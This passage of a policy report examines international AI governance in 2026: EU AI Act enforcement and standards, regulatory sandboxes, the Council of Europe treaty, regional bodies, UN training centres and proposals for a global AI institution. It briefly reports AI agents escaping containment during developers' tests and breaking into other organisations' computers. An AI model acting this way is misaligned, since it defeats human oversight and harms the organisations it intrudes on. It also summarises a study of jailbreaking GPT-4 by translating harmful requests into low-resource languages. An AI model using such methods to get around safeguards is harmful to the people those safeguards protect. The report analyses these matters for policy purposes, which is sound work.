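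It is uncertain whether the Act covers those incidents. Its text excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers have contested its reach on this point (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This is a sensible reading of the law's purpose, but a court might read the Act more narrowly. Even if the Commission won, it could apply the rules only after containment had failed.

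The AI Office is also small for its task. The Commission announced a new enforcement team of 38 people in July, McNeil (2026) reported, and a scientific panel of 60 experts advises the Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a study by the policy group Pour Demain that found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030. The 2026 amendments gave the Office the right to inspect premises and interview people. But Mondaq describes that right as part of the Office's supervision of AI systems, such as a chatbot built by the underlying model's developer, and not of the models themselves.

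### From legal duty to test method

The Act requires software that screens job applicants, for example, to be appropriately accurate, but sets no figure. A company needs to know what to measure, whose applications to test the software on, and how to record the result. European standards are supposed to specify these details.

The Commission asks the two main European standards committees, CEN and CENELEC, for a standard. Their experts draft it, and national standards bodies comment and vote. If the Commission finds that the text meets the law's requirements, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators then presume that a company following the standard fulfils the duties the standard covers. A company may use another method, but must then prove that it is good enough.

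The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025 that it later moved to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines, which is one reason the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), it covers how companies should run a quality management system, including how to monitor products after sale. It therefore does not settle how accurate the hiring software has to be.

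CEN and CENELEC have long-standing agreements with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. A European committee can adopt an international standard unchanged, or the two sides can draft one together and vote in parallel. Europe has already adopted the ISO/IEC vocabulary for AI. It did not adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management, unchanged because that standard was written to help an organisation manage its own risks and objectives, while the Act protects the people a system affects. ISO and the IEC published guidance on attacks against AI systems, ISO/IEC 27090, on the same day the EU cited EN 18286. European experts could draw on this guidance more easily because technical threats differ less between legal systems.

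European standards also spread beyond the EU. CEN has members in 34 countries, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Turkey. Each member must adopt every European standard as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. Companies in these non-EU countries can still choose whether to follow the standard, but their national standard will be the same as Germany's.

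None of this yet helps with frontier models, because by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. It pointed companies to the Code of Practice instead, although the Code does not give them the legal presumption that standards would. The standards process is also hard for outsiders to follow. In November the European Ombudsman announced that it had asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

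The Act allows a foreign laboratory to assess high-risk systems for the EU market if its country has a mutual recognition agreement with the EU and the laboratory meets equivalent requirements. Europe may be cautious about allowing this, as European countries already recognise higher levels of Common Criteria certification from one another than from countries elsewhere.

### Sandboxes and testing facilities

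Each EU country must set up at least one regulatory sandbox for AI. The amendments moved the deadline from August 2026 to 2 August 2027, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The AI Office may also run an EU-wide sandbox, with priority for small companies.

A company and the regulator agree on a plan for each trial, and the regulator writes an exit report at the end. Authorities across the EU are supposed to take the report into account when they assess the product, so the report has some value outside the country where it was issued. A company that follows the plan in good faith avoids fines under the Act, but remains liable if its product harms someone.

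Spain ran an early pilot to test how companies could meet the requirements for high-risk systems, and its AI supervisor published guidance based on the lessons in December 2025. Luxembourg's sandbox brings together 11 authorities and innovation bodies, partly to sort out overlapping duties. *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, an article on the OECD's website, presents both as useful examples but acknowledges that regulators often lack technical staff and that the effects of sandboxes are hard to measure. Italy did not name the two agencies that will run its sandboxes until October 2026.

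So far, the main result is advice on how to comply. That could save small companies much legal work, but it gives other countries little evidence about whether a system is safe. National sandboxes may also interpret the same law differently, and companies could look for the most lenient regulator.

In 2023, the EU and national governments also began funding four networks of testing and experimentation facilities, for health care, farming, manufacturing and cities. Each network receives €40–60 million over five years. A company can try a farm robot in real fields or get help from hospitals with diagnostic software. The facilities offer equipment and expertise that a small company could not afford, but they do not license products. Regulators can send sandbox participants to the facilities for technical tests. The AI Act also provides for separate testing centres to support the authorities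 that police the market.

The facilities are a promising model for other regions because countries share the cost and specialise. However, they test products for particular industries, and a centre set up to test milking robots would need different staff and far more computing power to evaluate a frontier model.

### Does the size of the EU market spread its rules?

Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012, argues that Europe's large market leads a company to follow European rules everywhere only if the company cannot easily give up its European customers and a separate version for them would be difficult or expensive.

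AI models meet the second condition in part. Training a frontier model twice would be very expensive, so a developer that documents its training data or secures its weights for Europe has already done most of the work needed to do the same elsewhere. But it can easily delay a release in Europe or switch off a feature there.

Companies have sometimes applied EU rules worldwide and sometimes treated the EU separately. When the EU's data-protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company's terms to its American company's terms, which took them out of the law's reach. In 2024 Meta, Facebook's parent company, withheld from the EU a model that could process images because it considered European regulation unpredictable.

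Several leading American developers have signed the Code of Practice, but their signatures are weaker evidence of European influence than they seem, because many of these companies had already promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to publish similar safety frameworks. The Code made those promises more detailed and gave a regulator a reason to check them, but it probably did not change the companies' basic approach.

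Other governments have copied the AI Act selectively. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, places special duties on "high-impact" systems, a category that resembles the EU's high-risk one. Japan's 2025 law imposes no penalties. Both countries trade heavily with the EU, so the size of the EU market cannot explain the difference. South Korea may have found the European text a convenient starting point.

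The EU's threat to exclude a model from its market is weaker if the US government might withdraw the model anyway. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026). The EU's control over access to its market is more likely to spread duties to test, document and report than to stop anyone developing a model.

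### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI opened for signature on 5 September 2024. It is the first binding international treaty on AI, but it takes effect only once enough countries ratify it. When the EU signed, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen wrote that the AI Act "goes global", according to Eunews. Two years later she signed the September call for a global AI institution.

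The convention resembles the AI Act less than her phrase suggests. The AI Act regulates products in detail, whereas the convention requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Council of Europe's summary, governments must ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, can get enough information to challenge an important decision, and can complain to an authority. Governments must also have risks assessed repeatedly, act on the findings, and be able to ban or suspend particular uses. The convention sets no compute threshold and prescribes no tests.

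These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, each state may either apply the convention's provisions directly or take "other measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. The second option is flexible enough that a government could do very little. This arrangement was a compromise, because the United States and some other governments had wanted to leave private companies out. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records that Norway will apply the provisions directly, the EU will rely on the AI Act, and Ukraine will take other measures.

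States also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research and development, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Because of that condition, an agent that opens private files during a test might come under the convention even if a court decided that the AI Act did not apply.

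A Conference of the Parties, made up of officials from the countries that have joined, will monitor how they carry out the treaty. It can hold public hearings and make recommendations, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. Its oversight is closer to self-reporting than to nuclear safeguards. The preamble, reproduced by the legal website lagen.nu, allows for "further instruments to address specific issues", so members could later add a protocol on testing frontier models.

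By 23 October 2026, the Dutch database listed 21 signatories: the EU, 15 of the Council's members, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council members. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the remaining four must come from members. The convention would enter into force at least three months after the last required ratification, so even if the remaining ratifications came in December 2026, it would not be in force before April 2027.

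Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) draws on the lawyer Mujib Jimoh to discuss why governments have hesitated to ratify the treaty. Signing improves their reputation immediately, but ratification takes parliamentary time and may require new laws. Governments may also worry that the Conference of the Parties could gradually develop common expectations about what the treaty's vague duties mean. Jimoh calls the result "expressive hard law", a treaty that is binding in form but so far mostly a signal. Signatories are still legally obliged not to defeat the treaty's purpose while they decide whether to ratify.

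### Why other regions joined two older treaties

The delay looks less serious when compared with the Council of Europe's earlier treaties on data protection and cybercrime. Both also started slowly, but countries far from Europe eventually joined them.

| | Data protection (Convention 108) | Cybercrime (Budapest Convention) | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | January 1981 | November 2001 | September 2024 |
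| In force | October 1985 | July 2004 | Not by late October 2026 |
| First party outside Europe | Uruguay, 2013 | United States, 2007 | None |
| Main practical benefit | Helps a country's case for receiving European data | Faster access to evidence abroad; police training | Mostly reputation |

Convention 108 requires countries to protect personal data and give people rights over it. By 2019, seven more countries outside Europe had followed Uruguay in joining: Mauritius, Senegal, Tunisia, Cape Verde, Mexico, Argentina and Morocco. Access to European data was an important reason to join. Companies can send personal data from the EU more easily to a country whose protection the Commission considers adequate, which matters to a country with call centres serving European customers. Under the EU's data law, the Commission should take membership of Convention 108 into account when it assesses a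 country's protection. Membership does not guarantee a favourable decision, and it isn't required for one. Argentina and Uruguay already had theirs when they joined, and Japan obtained one without joining.

Countries that join the Budapest Convention can immediately get other members' help in securing electronic evidence. Members make hacking and related acts crimes, give their police powers to secure such evidence, and keep a contact point open day and night. A prosecutor in Ghana whose suspect used an American email service can ask the United States to preserve the data before anyone deletes it. This made American membership valuable to the other members. The Council of Europe also trains police and judges and helps governments draft laws, often with EU money. By 2025 the convention had around 80 parties, more than 30 of them outside Europe.

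Joining Convention 108 can help a country with data transfers, but joining the AI convention brings no comparable benefit yet. The EU could create one by making it easier for the convention's members to have their test results recognised. Members could also share evidence, since a government investigating an escaped agent may need logs from a developer in another country. Both benefits would require new agreements, and recognising test results would also require laboratories that European regulators trust.

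The older treaties also had limits that probably apply to AI. An update to Convention 108 opened for signature in 2018 and still lacked the ratifications it needed seven years later, which is far too slow for rules about frontier models. China, Russia and India stayed out of the Budapest Convention, and Russia promoted a rival UN treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024. India objected partly because it had not helped write the convention. The Council of Europe invited more outsiders to negotiate the AI convention. Ten non-European countries took part, and five of them have signed it. None of the ten was African, and Japan was the only one from East, South or Southeast Asia.

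## Southeast Asia, Africa and the Asia-Pacific: shared guidance and local testing

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the African Union (AU) and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) publish guidance, train officials and encourage their members to experiment, but they cannot fine an AI developer or take its product off the market. In the Diplomatic Courier, Louisa Tomar of the Center for International Private Enterprise argues that regional bodies are better placed than global ones to build trust and lower the cost of compliance. She offers no data, and practical experience varies widely. Singapore has been running tests with companies for several years, while the regional organisations have mostly produced documents.

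### ASEAN's guide and safety network

ASEAN's digital ministers released a voluntary Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024, mainly for companies. It advises them to estimate how likely a system is to cause harm and how serious the harm would be, then decide how closely people should supervise it. For example, a shop might let software recommend shoes by itself, but a hospital would want a doctor to confirm a diagnosis. Much of this advice comes from a framework that Singapore published in 2019, so one country's guidance became the region's within about five years. ASEAN added a supplement on generative AI in 2025.

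Agreement was easier because no member had to change its laws. Members can still go further, as Vietnam did by passing a binding AI law in December 2025. Because the guide is voluntary, a company that sells in both Vietnam and Singapore still faces two quite different sets of obligations.

In October 2025 ASEAN's leaders also backed a regional AI Safety Network, with Malaysia as its main promoter. Members would share research and good practice and help one another build expertise. This would fill a gap, because Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in the international network of AI institutes.

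Whether the new network tests AI systems will depend largely on money. ASEAN's members all pay the same amount towards its secretariat in Jakarta, so the budget is limited by what the poorest member can afford. For years, that budget was about $20 million for all of ASEAN's work. A safety network funded the same way could hold workshops, but a richer member or outside donors would have to pay for a laboratory.

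### Singapore's tests

Singapore began with a toolkit called AI Verify, which its technology and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), released in 2022. IMDA published the code the following year. A company answers questions about how it manages its AI system, such as who monitors it, and runs technical tests for qualities such as fairness. The software then produces a report with no pass mark, so a customer can see what the company checked but must decide whether the results are good enough. IMDA added Project Moonshot, a toolkit for testing large language models, in 2024.

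In February 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation began a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The British bank Standard Chartered took part. Andrews reports in *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives* that an independent firm evaluated one of the bank's applications and that the bank compared its own approach with the firm's. The application was still being trialled that autumn while the bank considered what it had learned.

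The main lessons of the pilot were practical:

- General benchmarks reveal little about whether a particular bank or hospital can rely on its application, so testers first had to work out which failures would matter there.
- Organisations rarely had suitable test data and often had to create it.
- Testers who looked only at final answers could miss mistakes in earlier steps, such as retrieving the wrong document.
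- AI models were useful for grading answers, but only if people checked the grades.

Singapore opened the programme to more companies in July 2025 as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. It is closer to a testbed than to the EU's regulatory sandboxes, because Singapore has no general AI law for a regulator to relax. Josh Lee of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told Andrews that Singapore chose testing because companies might avoid a small country that regulated too early, whereas an international testing centre could attract them.

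An earlier Singaporean sandbox, for privacy technology, shows how such a programme can help across borders. In 2023 Mastercard used it to test sharing information between countries with homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it. The company said that consulting many of the people involved in regulation at once had sped up the work.

### From soft standards to formal ones

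When the AI sandbox opened, Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, hoped companies would help start "soft" standards that could become "the basis for the eventual establishment of formal standards". That had not happened by autumn 2025, when Sang Hao Chung, an IMDA official, still described the results as "valuable inputs" for eventual testing standards.

An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, so one based on the 2025 trials would be unlikely before 2028. Singapore could move faster at home by issuing a Technical Reference, a provisional national standard that industry tries out before it becomes permanent.

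So far, formal standards have influenced Singapore's tests more than the reverse. The country's testing framework maps its 11 principles to ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's risk-management framework and the Hiroshima code of conduct. Following existing standards in this way has a real benefit. A Mastercard executive told Andrews that it lets the company apply one set of controls in many countries.

Singapore's financial regulator offers the best domestic example of soft rules becoming firmer. In 2018 it published principles for financial companies' use of AI, which it built on in later work. Seven years later, in November 2025, it proposed detailed guidelines on managing AI risks. These are still some way from a standard test that a foreign laboratory could repeat.

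Singapore uses binding laws as well as voluntary measures. Digital Watch Observatory's *AI Safety at the Global Level* reports that Teo wants policymakers to turn safety findings into "operable guardrails", including laws where necessary. She cited a new Singaporean law that places duties on services hosting harmful AI-generated images. The government has also proposed an international treaty, which the next section covers.

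Like Europe's testing facilities, the sandbox is of limited use for an agreement on frontier models because it tests particular products. A bank needs to know whether its chatbot gives customers correct information, not whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid.

### The African Union and APEC

In July 2024, the African Union's Executive Council endorsed a Continental AI Strategy that runs to 2030. It calls for governments to write national strategies, train people and invest in computing and data. Better data about African people and languages is a priority, because a medical AI system trained mostly on European patients may make more mistakes with African patients.

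The AU had good reason to choose a strategy over a treaty. Its members adopted a convention on cybersecurity and data protection in 2014 but took nine years to provide the 15 ratifications needed to bring it into force. An AI treaty delayed that long would be out of date by the time it took effect.

The strategy leaves most of the spending to governments, companies and donors. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments backed the idea of a $60 billion AI fund, but that sum was a target and had not yet been raised. The strategy doesn't set up a continental testing laboratory. Kenya probably has the most relevant experience, through its work with the network of AI institutes, and could share it with its neighbours.

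APEC has 21 members around the Pacific, including the United States, China and Russia. Its leaders adopted an AI Initiative for 2026–2030 at their meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea, in November 2025. The initiative promotes training, investment in infrastructure and the use of AI for economic growth, and South Korea offered to set up an Asia-Pacific AI centre. The initiative is one of the few AI texts that both the American and Chinese governments have accepted. They could accept it easily because APEC's commitments are not binding and the initiative does not ask them to restrain their developers.

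APEC has a small secretariat in Singapore and pays for much of its project work with voluntary contributions from members. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Beyond western paradigms* (2025) describes a shift in APEC's documents by late 2024 from principles to "operational implementation". The paper's examples include using AI to scan and track shipping containers. These are useful projects for a trade organisation, but they involve using AI rather than checking whether it is safe, so they give little reason to think that APEC could evaluate a frontier model.

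### What 327 documents can show

The most ambitious case for this way of working is *Pragmatic pluralism* (2025), a report by Aleksei Turobov, Diane Coyle and Verity Harding at the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy. They analysed 327 policy documents and press releases that APEC, ASEAN, the AU and the G20 group of large economies issued between 2015 and 2024. An earlier part of the project covered 72 APEC documents, and Turobov's *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (2025) counted 71 from the G20. If those totals did not change, the other 184 came from ASEAN and the AU.

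The paper describes a "pragmatic pluralism", meaning that different regions pursue similar goals by different means. It argues that governments should look for "functional equivalence" instead of insisting on identical laws. For instance, ASEAN's voluntary standards and the EU's legal duties could be equally good at reducing algorithmic bias. The paper also argues that training officials can work better than punishment where governments lack the capacity to carry out rules, and that ASEAN gains influence by hosting discussions in which rival powers have to take part.

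This is a sensible account of what the four organisations want, and it explains why copying the AI Act might fail in a country without enough regulators. But documents cannot show whether the two approaches work equally well. Suppose hiring software unfairly rejects 10% of applicants and a safeguard would halve that rate. If a law leads 90% of companies to use the safeguard, the overall rate falls to 5.5%. If a voluntary guide persuades 30% of companies, it falls only to 8.5%, even though the law and the guide could contain the same words about fairness. To find out whether they were equivalent, someone would have to count the companies that complied and test their software.

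The Bennett School of Public Policy's descriptions differ on how strict ASEAN's rules are. The report's summary refers to voluntary standards, while *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) says Southeast Asian countries "mandate algorithmic safeguards". Some of those countries have binding rules, but ASEAN's guide is not binding.

The study's finding on data also shows why a forum's statements are a poor guide to its members' behaviour. According to the study, APEC and the G20 favour letting data cross borders, while ASEAN and the AU put more weight on keeping control of it at home. Seven ASEAN countries also belong to APEC, so their governments have endorsed both positions, and only their laws and trade practices would show which one they follow.

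The membership of these forums also weakens the claim that they represent a "third path" away from the great powers. The Bennett School gives their share of the world economy as 62%, but its earlier article used the same figure for APEC alone. Much of APEC's share comes from the United States and China, which also belong to the G20. The study may show that the great powers cooperate in some places while competing in others, but that gives less support to the idea of an independent bloc.

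The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, based at Fudan University in Shanghai, is more cautious about such a bloc. It expects poorer countries to cooperate loosely on issues like the price of computing power, because their technology and regulatory preferences differ too much for them to form a third pole soon. It recommends mutual recognition of regional sandboxes and testing tools. There would be little to recognise for now, because an AI Verify report has no pass mark and a sandbox report may cover only one product in one setting.

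A follow-up by the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) covers 1,041 documents from nine international bodies. The larger sample is less likely to be a selection of unusual texts, but it doesn't solve the main problem. Organisations use press releases to present their cooperation as a success, so they rarely mention failed projects or members that ignored the guidance.

### The UN's 27 centres

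The United Nations supports a more practical network, the Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. Saudi Arabia and Kenya promoted it at the General Assembly, following a report by the Secretary-General on voluntary funding (Riyadh Daily, *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event*). By February 2026, 14 countries had nominated institutions. The network formally began in Geneva on 5 July with members from 19 countries and organisations (Shanghai Municipal Government, *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a summit in Barbados that it had 27 centres in five regions by late November (WAM, 2026).

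The centres mainly train people and share resources. Each fills in an "offer sheet" listing the services it can provide to others, and the network is preparing blueprints for countries that want to set up their own centre, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). The members also plan shared courses and wider access to computing and data.

Saudi Arabia's Women Elevate programme offers women a 26-hour online AI course that ends in a Microsoft certificate. In about a year, 29,000 women registered and 6,000 from 86 countries finished. Kenya used a version of the course to train more than 300 women in its foreign ministry. The organisers report a completion rate of 89%, but only about 21% of those who registered have finished, so the reported rate cannot cover all of them. Many may not have started yet. Teaching thousands of people the basics of AI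 is a real achievement, though very few of them will be able to evaluate a model afterwards.

The network's announced joint activities do not include model evaluation, though some members do it in their own research. The Indian Institute of Technology Madras, India's first centre in the network, helped create a test set that measures whether language models repeat Indian stereotypes about caste, religion and other characteristics. Work like this could be the start of a shared testing programme.

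The network of UN centres could be valuable for testing because it includes members outside the network of AI institutes. Fudan University, whose centre led the temporary secretariat, lists Brazil, China, India and the African Union among the signatories of the cooperation framework in Geneva, and none of them belongs to the institutes' network. Kenya belongs to both networks, so it could introduce the institutes' methods to the UN centres. China might accept test methods more easily from a group it helped to found than from one that left it out.

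Help from large companies also carries a risk of dependence. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that the UN relies on private companies for computing, expertise and investment, and so may strengthen the firms whose power worries its own scientific panel. A training course that leads to a Microsoft certificate is open to this criticism. But poor countries that refused all help from large companies might have no training or computing at all. A reasonable compromise would be to let companies pay for general courses but not for the staff who evaluate their models.

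### Why languages need their own tests

The strongest technical reason for local testing is that a model's behaviour can change with the language, as members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes found in joint tests. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on this and other questions of national capacity in November 2026. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the panel's findings: models perform substantially worse in many underrepresented languages, and safety protections are easier to bypass in some languages with little training data.

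An early experiment shows how large the second effect can be. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful English requests, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back. Fewer than 1% of the requests succeeded in English, compared with about 53% in Zulu. An attacker who tried each request in Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani would have succeeded at least once with 79% of them. GPT-4 is an old model and developers have worked on the problem since, but the panel's brief suggests that they have not solved it. An attacker doesn't need to speak Zulu to use this method, so the weakness matters to people everywhere.

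The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says it is still unclear whether models themselves become less safe in languages other than English or whether the filters companies place around them work less well. It also points out that some technical knowledge is available mainly in these languages. Tests in English alone could therefore underestimate what a model can help someone do.

A global test can easily miss such problems. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 2% of risky prompts in English and 12% in another language, which accounts for 5% of its use. A test of 1,000 prompts in the same proportions would include only 50 in that language. About 19 answers in English and six in the other language would be unsafe, or 2.5% overall. That is close to the English rate, even though speakers of the other language face six times the risk.

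A centre that tested only the smaller language would need about 450 prompts to estimate the 12% rate to within three percentage points at the 95% confidence level. Even a poor country could afford this, but finding people who know both the language and the subject is harder. Machine translation may miss slang, local laws or the way people phrase requests, so the panel's brief recommends developing test sets with native speakers.

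Neighbouring countries could share much of this work. Kiswahili is spoken in several East African countries, and Malay and Indonesian are close enough for Malaysia, Indonesia, Brunei and Singapore to start from many of the same prompts. Regional centres are therefore well placed to specialise in local languages, and an institute in London or San Francisco would struggle to match them.

### Testing without access

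One objection to local testing is that a centre needs access to a model to test it. According to Onmanorama (2026), the UN panel's July 2026 report found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The panel also found that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, according to Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them*. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports that developing countries often depend on systems they cannot inspect or audit.

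How serious this is depends on the test:

| Test | Access needed | Who can usually get it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety in a local language, after release | An ordinary paid account | Most centres, if the model is on sale in their country |
| A local adaptation of an open-weight model | The weights and rented chips | Centres with some engineers and a modest budget |
| Safety before release | An agreement with the developer | A few national AI institutes |
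| Dangerous abilities with the safeguards switched off | A special version and a secure laboratory | Fewer still |

Most local-language tests are in the first row. The developer may change the model without warning, or close the account of a tester who keeps asking for dangerous information. Outside testers also see only the finished product, so a Kenyan centre might find that a chatbot gives dangerous answers in Kiswahili but not know whether the model or a filter had failed. It could still report the failure, and the developer could look for the cause.

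Local testing may be even more useful for adapted models. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's view that countries can use existing systems, adapt open models or build their own. The panel considers it affordable to combine open models, rented computing and carefully chosen local data. A health ministry that adapts a model this way becomes partly responsible for its behaviour. Because further training can weaken the original safeguards, the foreign developer's test results would no longer be enough, and the ministry would need someone nearby to test the adapted version.

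In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, argues, much as Goldberg does, that AI can cause harm wherever people use it without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions, not only at the frontier. He is right, and regional centres can start work without access to the newest models. But the objection still holds for the most dangerous abilities. A centre with an ordinary account cannot check a model before its release, and the agents that escaped in 2026 did so during developers' own tests. For those cases, regional centres would need an agreement with the developers or a national institute willing to share its findings.

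## The proposals of 2026 for a global AI institution

In autumn 2026, 135 world leaders raised concerns about AI during the main week of the UN General Assembly, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Between September and November, four initiatives called for international rules or institutions for advanced AI. China had already signed an agreement with 28 other countries in July to found an organisation of its own.

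The Chinese-led agreement is the only signed text that sets up an organisation. Leaders also signed a Finnish-Norwegian call and a French one, but both are declarations and create no legal duties. Singapore's treaty and the UN's risk-management framework are still only proposals.

| Initiative | Supporters | Legal form | Powers | Role of regional bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July | 29 countries, including China | Signed agreement to found an organisation | Promotes cooperation; no announced power to inspect | None announced |
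| Finnish-Norwegian call, 21 September | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | Signed declaration | None; asks states to explore an institution that could enable verification | Would help to develop common standards |
| UN framework convention, 26 September | Singapore; Türkiye made a similar call | Idea for a treaty | Left open | Left open |
| Paris Call, 9 November | At first, six states and ten companies | Signed declaration | None; companies promise to help outside evaluators | Uses the work of the AI institutes' network, to which the EU belongs |
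| Bridgetown call, 23 November | The UN Secretary-General and Barbados | Political appeal | None; asks for independent oversight | UN training centres and shared regional computing |

### The Finnish-Norwegian call

The leaders of Finland and Norway published their appeal on 21 September, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers that summer. The text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

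- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
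- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The first request is addressed to companies, although only governments can make testing mandatory. The third is also cautious, because an institution that "enables" verification might only approve test methods and leave the checking to national bodies. The signatories agreed only to explore an institution, although The Straits Times described the declaration as a call for binding international oversight.

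A capability threshold should last longer than a compute threshold, because better algorithms do not make it obsolete. But somebody has to test a model to know whether it has crossed the threshold, and the AI institutes' joint tests showed that the choice of tasks can completely change a model's score. States would therefore have to agree on the threshold, the test and what they would do once they had convened, all of which the call leaves for later.

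Its first 22 signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Early reports of 22 countries counted signatories. Eleven of the countries are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

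The United States and China, where most frontier development takes place, were not among them. Nor were Britain, France, Japan, India or any Latin American country. South Korea was also absent, so half the members of the AI institutes' network were missing. The call stayed open to other leaders, and seven weeks later the French declaration listed it among the preparatory efforts.

### Singapore's framework convention

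Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that states should explore all options, including a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards, as Garekar reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026). President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye also asked for a common international legal framework in his speech.

Balakrishnan thought AI might need an institution that does some of what the International Telecommunication Union and the IAEA do. He cited both as bodies that set common technical standards, so he was probably thinking more of shared rules than of surprise inspections. He thought it was too late to ask for a halt, because the superpowers are rivals and companies with frontier models stand to make so much money. But he wanted rigorous testing before release, limits on what autonomous systems may do and ways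 to intervene when they go wrong.

The time it takes to get from a framework convention to detailed rules varies widely. The UN climate convention's first binding emission targets did not take effect until 2005, 13 years after governments adopted its text. Governments moved much faster to protect the ozone layer. They signed a framework convention in March 1985 and the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that deplete ozone, in September 1987. The protocol was in force by January 1989.

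The ozone treaties are probably the better model for AI. Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without every parliament ratifying the change, which would help with a technology that changes every few months. The protocol also restricts trade in those chemicals with countries that stay out. The EU belongs to it alongside its member states, so an AI convention could also admit regional bodies as members. But the ozone talks succeeded quickly because only a few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were on the way and the US government wanted a deal. AI also has few leading producers, but no substitutes are on the way and the US government does not want a deal.

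### The Paris Call

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six states signed it: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. All except France had already signed the Finnish-Norwegian call.

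The Paris Call's main novelty is that companies signed it alongside governments. The first ten companies to sign were OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google and Meta did not sign, nor did China or the United States, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion.

It is unclear exactly who has joined since. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* lists Japan among the first supporters, but Stanciuc does not. Two weeks later Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

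The declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), identifies an urgent need for "tangible and immediate results" in areas including incident reporting and verification. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) lists the commitments in more detail. Governments, developers and researchers will:

- create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, using the work of the AI institutes' network;
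- test in particular for help with cyberattacks, help with nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control;
- publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format and collect them in a public repository;
- strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

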